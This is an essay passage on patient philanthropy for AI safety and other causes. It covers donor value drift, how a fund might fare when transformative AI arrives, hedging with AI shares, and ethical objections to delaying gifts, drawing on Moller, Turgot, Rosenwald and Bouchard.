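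A survey of Giving What We Can members suggests that wealthier donors drift less, so the movement may lose money more slowly than it loses people. Donors can guard against their own drift by moving their money into an institution. At Dickens's rates, money that an individual holds for 20 years has a 12% chance of still going to its original purpose, compared with 90% for money in an institution. He thought it might be easier to halve the rate at which individuals drift than to reduce the risk of extinction slightly, though he had no real analysis to support this.

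People who leave a movement often keep their skills. A researcher who moves from an AI safety charity to a government agency may do more for safety there, even if a survey counts them as lost. Counting members also wouldn't show a change in the aims of those who stay, which could happen if AI companies hired most of the field's researchers and gave them more commercial problems to study.

Research fields also depend on their funders. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security was serious enough that the Patient Philanthropy Fund used its first grant to help a specialist describe the field afterwards. A field with several medium-sized funders is more likely to last until 2045 than one that relies on a single large funder.

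An institution can preserve a purpose better than an investment can. When Boston spent its first $435,000 on a technical school, Andrew Carnegie gave an equal sum. The school had more than 1,000 students by 1958, and in 1993 it was still training people for technical jobs, over a century after Franklin's loans to craftsmen had ended. By then it had only 300 students and almost no income besides tuition. But its teachers could change the courses as trades changed, while the loan scheme had depended on apprentices, who no longer existed.

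### What the money would buy when TAI arrives

A fund that survives until transformative AI arrives could be worth far more or far less than its balance suggests. AI might make capital (machines, buildings and the companies that own them) extremely productive. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI and robots can do all the work people do, almost all income will go to the owners of capital. Those who save the most would then own a growing share of all wealth.

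A patient fund's share of world wealth matters more than its size in dollars. If every investor's holdings grow tenfold, the fund can buy far more AI labour and manufactured goods, because those become cheap, but it can't buy more of what remains scarce, such as land or politicians' attention, because other investors also have ten times as much to bid. A donor who wants to pay for AI research assistants should therefore be more optimistic about saving than one who wants to influence legislation.

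Interest rates could also change before TAI arrives. The lone donor's rule, r = δ + ηg, describes ordinary savers too if g is the growth rate of their consumption. With η = 1, if people came to expect their consumption to grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, real interest rates would rise by eight percentage points, because people who expect to soon be much richer have less reason to save. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five points, because savers might not live to spend the money.

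In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that low long-term real interest rates showed markets did not expect TAI within the next 30 years. The low rates are evidence of what investors believed, but investors can be slow to notice a change that has never happened before.

The practical danger for a fund is long-term bonds. Suppose a fund buys a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years and yields 2% after inflation. If evidence of TAI pushed the yield to 7% soon afterwards, the bond would lose about three-quarters of its market value, just when the fund might want to sell it. Short-term bonds would lose much less. If TAI were late and rates stayed low, the long-term bond would be a safe way to have a known sum in the 2050s.

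The fund's owners also need to keep their legal rights. Dickens's 0.05% yearly rate of seizure comes from a century in which rich countries had no revolutions. TAI could cause an upheaval at least as large as the Russian and Chinese revolutions, and Trammell and Patel think preventing extreme inequality would require heavy taxes on capital. A one-off 20% chance of losing the fund when TAI arrives would be much worse than the 1.5% risk that builds up over 30 years at Dickens's rate. Holding assets in several countries protects against one hostile government but not against a coordinated tax or an AI takeover.

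### Choosing investments and hedging with AI shares

Patience alone is not a reason to take more investment risk. Under the assumptions of Robert Merton's 1969 result, which also supports a constant spending rate, the best mix of investments depends on their expected returns, how they move together and how much risk the investor can bear, not on how long the investor is willing to wait.

A patient fund could hold investments that are hard to sell, since it may not need cash for decades. But investors in American private equity do not seem to have earned anything extra for locking up their money. Private equity has historically returned about three percentage points a year more than listed shares, but investors could have matched that by borrowing to buy small, cheap listed companies. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives roughly $10 million as the size at which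 the fund could start buying stakes in private companies.

Shares in AI companies could be a useful hedge, because they would probably rise as transformative AI approached and give a fund more money when its work was most urgent. A fund might want them even if it expected them to earn less on average than other shares.

Suppose a global index fund will double by the time the donor needs the money. AI shares will rise fivefold if TAI is near by then, which has a 30% chance, and halve if it is not. On average they grow 1.85-fold, slightly less than the index. If a dollar does w times as much good when TAI is near as when it is not, moving the first dollar from the index into AI shares does more good when

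30% × w × (5 − 2) > 70% × (2 − 0.5), or w > 1.17.

If a dollar does twice as much good if TAI is near as it does otherwise (w = 2), and the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, the fund should hold about a quarter of its money in AI shares. It would then have 2.8 times its original money if TAI is near and 1.6 times if it is not. But if thousands of AI employees become rich when TAI is near, an extra dollar from a small fund may do less good then, and w could easily fall below 1.17, in which case the fund should hold no more AI shares than the index does.

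A donor saving specifically for a late arrival of transformative AI has even less reason to buy extra AI shares, because those shares would probably fall during a long delay. A global index fund already includes the large listed AI companies and will add their successors as they grow.

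## Ethical objections to waiting

Even a legal, safe fund that stays true to its purpose can leave people without help while it grows. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. A donor who invests $5,500 at 5% will have about $14,600 in 20 years, but someone the money could have saved may die this year. Critics of waiting say that people in need now have a stronger claim to help, that future people will be richer, that donors should not hold power over later generations, and that recipients could invest the money themselves.

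### People who need help now

In *Should we let people starve* (2006), the philosopher Dan Moller sets out the case for letting people die now in order to save more later. The argument assumes that future deaths matter as much as present ones, and that there will be cheap ways to save poor people's lives for the foreseeable future. If aid becomes cheaper or the donor's money grows, giving later will save more lives than giving today.

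Moller wanted to explain this argument rather than vindicate it, and he did little to defend its factual assumptions. He expected aid to become cheaper because medicines and transport do, but this looks doubtful, since donors tend to start with the people who are easiest to reach, and the rest cost more to help. The argument doesn't need that assumption if investments grow faster than the cost of saving a life.

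Rejecting the idea that people must always do the most good also does not easily avoid the question of timing. Someone who believes in saving lives whenever they would sacrifice little by doing so still has to decide when to give. They would think it odd to send $100 to an inefficient famine charity when a better one was available. Moller argues that giving at the wrong time wastes money in the same way, unless donors have a special relationship to present strangers that they lack with future ones. Laura Valentini (2011) put the issue more starkly by titling a paper on "the duty to withhold global aid now", though she began from the view that supporting aid to the very poor is the least the wealthy can do.

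Most people feel that a present death is more urgent than a future one. *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, a paper on the duty to support scientific research, offers an explanation based on uncertainty rather than time itself. If one person needs rescue today and another in a year, something may happen during the year that makes the later rescue unnecessary. If both were certain to suffer the same injury without help, it is hard to see why the date should matter. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give a similar example of a donor who can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years. They think the donor should clearly save the two.

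Special duties to the living are harder to dismiss. A donor whose country or company harmed people alive today has a duty to them that helping someone else's grandchildren cannot fulfill. The size of each person's claim may matter too. A child with malaria may face a large risk of death without treatment, while a fund for the far future typically lowers the risk to each of billions of people by a minute amount. Anyone who compares claims one person at a time, instead of adding them up, will help the child even if the fund would save more lives in total.

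Over short periods, even a mild preference for helping people alive today can justify giving now. If the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the incomes of the poorest tenth have risen, a dollar invested at 5% for 20 years will save about 1.6 times as many lives as a dollar given now. A donor who gives people in danger today more than 1.6 times as much weight as people in danger in 20 years should therefore give now.

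In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, even on the lowest of their three estimates of how many people will live in the future. Spent on bednets, $100 saves 0.025 lives. A mild preference for helping people alive today would not outweigh this 4,000-fold difference. But the difference depends on guesses, including that spending $1 billion well would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes AI might otherwise cause.

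Greaves and MacAskill use saving to answer people who doubt that anyone can predictably help the far future. Even if nothing would work today, a society could save money in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and spend it when a good enough opportunity appeared. A sceptic would then have to show that no such opportunity will ever come. Greaves and colleagues suggest that private donors could do the same through a foundation, and name the period before advanced AI is widely used as one time to spend the money. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) also discusses patient philanthropy as a way to help the far future, alongside faster economic growth and better institutions.

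Greaves and colleagues go further and call such help a duty. They argue that people must do what has the best effects when it is much better than the alternatives and the extra personal cost is fairly small. But this principle considers only the giver's personal cost. The person who goes without a bednet bears a much larger cost and never agreed to it. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* makes this objection, arguing that longtermists have no clear way to prioritize people in need today without abandoning central parts of their theory.

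A donor can keep both commitments by giving a fixed share to people in need now and choosing how to use the rest by its long-term effects. This means giving up the idea that every dollar must do the most good possible, which many donors will think worthwhile. Spending $5,500 on AI safety research this year leaves the same child without a bednet as saving it for research in 2045, so for donors concerned with AI, the claim of people in need is mostly an objection to their choice of cause rather than to waiting.

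Giving equal weight to future lives does not always favour waiting. *Ethical considerations in an era of mass drug administration* reports an argument by James Wilson of University College London that this weighting might justify putting most health resources into eradicating diseases now, because success would protect everyone born afterwards. Moller accepts that a healthier present generation leaves its descendants better off, but he thinks the effect is too uncertain to settle the question.

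Whether waiting does more good depends heavily on how long the problem would last without help. Suppose a country would stay poor for 150 years without help, and a gift today has a 1% chance of starting lasting growth. After a century only 50 years of poverty would remain to prevent, so waiting does more good only if the larger gift then has more than a 3% chance of working. If the country would have started to grow within the century anyway, waiting achieves nothing.

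Moller also noticed that waiting can be suspiciously pleasant for the donor. A rich person could buy a mansion, live in it for 30 years and leave the proceeds to charity, saving more lives than an immediate gift would have. He compares this to leaving one drowning man to save two others down the road. The comparison fits a donor who gives the money away irrevocably and gets nothing from the delay, but it is too generous to the mansion's owner, who lives in comfort during the wait and can change the will at any time.

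He did not conclude that donors should wait forever. Easily preventable deaths may largely end within a few centuries, and a trust that must last a thousand years may never help anyone. Donors may also reasonably prefer saving 100 people for certain to an even chance of saving 201.

### When the recipients will be richer

Bouchard assumes that investments earn 7% a year and that average world income grows by 2%. After 100 years, $1 million would become $868 million, and average income would rise from about $24,000 to $174,000. The typical person would then be richer than the typical American is now, so it seems perverse to withhold money from today's poor to give it to these richer people.

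The value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, at a rate set by η. For a gift of cash, the good done by waiting, divided by the good done by giving now, is

growth of the fund ÷ (recipient's later income ÷ recipient's present income)^η.

The table applies this to three pairs of recipients. The $700 income is an illustrative figure for someone in extreme poverty, and $9,300 is what it would become after a century of growth at 2.62% a year.

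| Recipient's income now | Recipient's income in 100 years | Result at η = 1 | Result at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | $174,000 | Waiting does 120 times as much good | Waiting does 17 times as much |
| $700 | $174,000 | Waiting does 3.5 times as much | Giving now does about 70 times as much |
| $700 | $9,300 | Waiting does 65 times as much | Waiting does 5 times as much |

A richer future is therefore not enough to make giving now better than waiting. If the donor would help an average person at either date, waiting is much better because the fund grows so much faster than incomes. Giving now is much better only if the donor can reach a very poor person today, can find nobody poor in 2126, and thinks the value of money falls steeply as income rises.

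The middle row is the best case for giving now, since a donor in 2126 would look for the poorest people, as donors do today. At η = 2, giving now does more good only if the poorest person within reach in 2126 has more than about $20,600 a year, close to today's world average. At η = 1, that person would need more than $600,000. So the choice depends mainly on whether the poorest countries catch up. One commenter on Bouchard's essay thought that by 2075 it would be fairly hard to find anyone living on less than $3 a day. That would be enormous progress, but many people would still have far less than $20,600 a year.

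The calculation's 7% return is generous. At 5% the fund would grow only 131-fold, and in the table's last row at η = 2, waiting would do a quarter less good than giving now, even before allowing for the risk of losing the money. The formula also treats recipients as interchangeable, although a person who dies in 2026 gets nothing from a gift in 2126. It leaves out what recipients earn by using the money early and what other donors and governments will have done by 2126. It also compares today with a single later date, whereas Trammell told Bouchard that his argument needs only some later date to be better than today.

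Galle makes a related objection to saving by American foundations. He argues that their wealth is growing so fast that saving moves money from a time when it is fairly scarce to one when they will have plenty. But he makes an exception for crises, and wants the law to reward foundations that spend or lend more during recessions. Even a world that is rich on average can be very short of money for a particular emergency, and a fund's savings could help then if its rules let it spend quickly.

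The objection that people will be richer later is much weaker if the wait for transformative AI is about 20 years rather than a century. After 20 years of 2% growth, the average person would be only 1.5 times as rich, while money earning 7% would have grown 3.9-fold. Greater wealth also doesn't make a catastrophe less bad for the people it kills. A more important concern is that richer governments could pay for their own safety work, leaving less for a private fund to do.

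A donor who wants to relieve poverty has to consider who will gain from TAI. If it makes nearly everyone rich, money saved until afterwards will come too late for the people who needed it. If the gains go mainly to the owners of capital, there may still be poor people, and the saved money will be able to do far more for them. Neither case involves pure time preference. The disagreement is about how fast the value of money falls and about who will be poor, which nobody can forecast well.

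### Donors who rule from the grave

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, who later ran France's finances, attacked founders of charitable institutions who want their will to last forever in *Foundation*, a 1756 article for the French *Encyclopédie*. Most of his case was about what founders cannot foresee. Europe, he wrote, was still covered with leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared. Staff who had never shared the founder's zeal walked past the sick without noticing them, and any inspectors would soon become as idle as the people they inspected. When inflation reduced a hospital's income, the hospital removed beds but kept paying the chaplains.

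Turgot also denied that founders had the right to bind people not yet born. "No work of man is made for immortality," he wrote, and if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, the living would have to plough up the graves to grow food. He thought governments could redirect or abolish old foundations. He wanted to replace them with voluntary subscriptions, like those common in Britain and Ireland, which would stop when the need stopped.

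Julius Rosenwald, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, reached a similar view as a donor. In 1929 he explained his dislike of perpetual endowments in the *Saturday Evening Post* and the *Atlantic Monthly* (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*). He told his foundation to close within 25 years of his death because he wanted later generations to make their own charitable choices (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*). He died in 1932, and the Alicia Patterson Foundation notes that his fund closed in 1948, nine years ahead of the deadline. A 1998 study from the Capital Research Center recommends that donors adopt the same 25-year limit voluntarily, without a law requiring it.

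Rosenwald's rule leaves plenty of room to plan for a late arrival of TAI, since a donor who dies in 2040 could leave a fund that lasts until 2065. Many of today's donors will still be alive in 2045 and can change their minds if the facts change, so waiting until then hardly counts as control by the dead. The objection is much stronger against funds meant to last for centuries.

A separate worry is that even a living donor can have too much power. Bouchard thinks it almost certain that patient foundations, if governments let them keep growing, would eventually contribute to oligarchy or authoritarian rule. Bouchard also points out that waiting is worthwhile only if investments grow faster than the economy, which is the condition the economist Thomas Piketty blames for rising inequality. Defenders of very long-lived funds cannot easily answer this, because the growth that lets a fund do more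 good also gives it more power. If a fund grows 7% a year while average incomes grow 2%, it becomes 2.6 times as large relative to those incomes in 20 years, and 120 times as large in a century.

The starting size of a fund matters as much as the length of the wait. A $10 million fund left to grow until 2045 would still be too small to threaten anyone. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with about $74 billion, would hold $286 billion after 20 years if it earned 7% a year and spent nothing. Its choices could then shape whole fields of research and the charities that depend on them, and voters would have no say.

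Taxpayers also have grounds to object, since they pay for the donor's deduction long before they see any benefit. Letting donors claim the deduction only when a charity spends the money would largely resolve this objection. One commenter on Bouchard's essay favoured tighter limits on long-lived funds but did not think donors should limit their own saving while other wealthy institutions, such as the Mormon church, kept saving. This is reasonable for a small fund, though every institution could use the same excuse.

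The best defence of a long-lived fund is that future people have no vote. Elected governments tend to neglect dangers that will arrive after the next election, and such a fund can serve the people who will face them. Greaves and MacAskill's sovereign wealth fund would also address the worry about private power, because the public would own it. They would write its purpose into the constitution to stop later governments from misusing the money. But this would bind later voters in just the way Turgot condemned. Ordinary legislation would be fairer to those voters but would protect the fund less.

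Private donors face the same trade-off. Fixed instructions go out of date, as in Turgot's example of the leper hospitals, while wide discretion lets trustees drift from the donor's purpose. A closing date limits both dangers. Trustees from outside the donor's circle would also help, because they are more likely to notice when the original plan no longer makes sense.

### Leaving the investing to recipients

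Bouchard argues that poor people should decide for themselves whether to invest a gift. They would surely object if a foundation took half of their wealth and invested it for them for 20 years, so it is strange to think that withholding a gift for the same purpose serves them better. If a donor insists on investment, Bouchard suggests fewer and larger gifts. Instead of giving $1,000 each to ten million people, the donor could give $1 million each to 10,000 people, who could afford to invest most of it.

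Poor recipients may also have better investments than a foundation does. Another commenter cited trials of cash transfers in which a metal roof, which spares a family from replacing its old one every two years, returned at least 19% a year, far more than shares earn. But a family needs only one roof, and a third commenter pointed out that gains in income fade from one generation to the next, so the high return does not compound for a century.

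The strongest reply is that the intended recipients may not exist yet. A donor who wants to help the poorest people of 2126 can give to their ancestors, but those ancestors will spend much of the money, and nobody knows which families to choose. A fund's managers can choose recipients once they know who is poorest. Bouchard doubts that this flexibility is worth much, since countries that are not poor today are unlikely to be among the poorest in 50 years. However, some of today's poor countries will probably escape poverty, and a donor cannot tell which.

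Respect for recipients' choices, even impatient ones, is a good reason to give cash to living adults, but a weaker guide to the interests of people who cannot yet choose. Where a fund is justified, people from the countries it is meant to help could control it. This would make the arrangement less paternalistic, and Bouchard thinks it would probably work better than a British foundation.

The argument is a weak objection to saving for work on AI. The benefits of an international agreement or safety research go to everyone, whether or not they pay, so even perfectly patient recipients would put too little of their own money into such work. The nearest equivalent is for a donor to give a research group ten years of funding now and let it hold the reserve. The group knows its needs better than the donor does and could offer staff longer contracts, but the donor could no longer move the money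 if the field changed.

### Whether the objections apply to research and training

Donors who prefer research and training to a fund avoid some of these objections but not all.

| Objection | Research, training and institutions | What the objection rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People need help now | Applies as much as it does to a fund | Special duties to the living, or pure time preference |
| Future people will be richer | Applies when the benefit is higher incomes, much less when it is avoiding a catastrophe | Forecasts of income and the falling value of money |
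| Donors should not rule later generations | Applies to institutions with fixed rules, less to trained people | Doubts about prediction, and political equality |
| Recipients could invest | Hardly applies | Respect for the choices of living people, including their impatience |

Spending money on a training grant, like putting it in an index fund, leaves a child without a bednet to protect against malaria. In one way the grant is worse, because money in the fund could still pay for relief if a famine began next year, but money already spent on training could not.

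Turgot aimed most of his criticism at hospitals, colleges and convents, so it also applies to donors who build institutions. Teaching people is safer, since they can disagree with the donor and pass on only what they find useful. My Jewish Learning's *Julius Rosenwald* quotes Rosenwald as saying that "real endowments are not money, but ideas." But a donor who pays for most of a young field also decides much of what its researchers study, and can shape a generation of them in ten years without leaving a fund behind.

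One objection applies only to stored money. Bouchard accuses patient donors of free-riding, since they wait for others to do the expensive early work and then claim credit for a cheap success. A commenter suggested that someone who wanted to promote gay rights in 1900 might have done best to save until public opinion began to shift. Bouchard replied that opinion shifts because people campaign, and that the cost of the later victory should include the early campaigning. The commenter thought money could have done little in 1900, whoever spent it.

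Early work in AI safety includes training the researchers and building the organisations that donors who save until 2045 will need. A donor who saves most of a budget can answer the charge of free-riding on this work by paying for some of it now.
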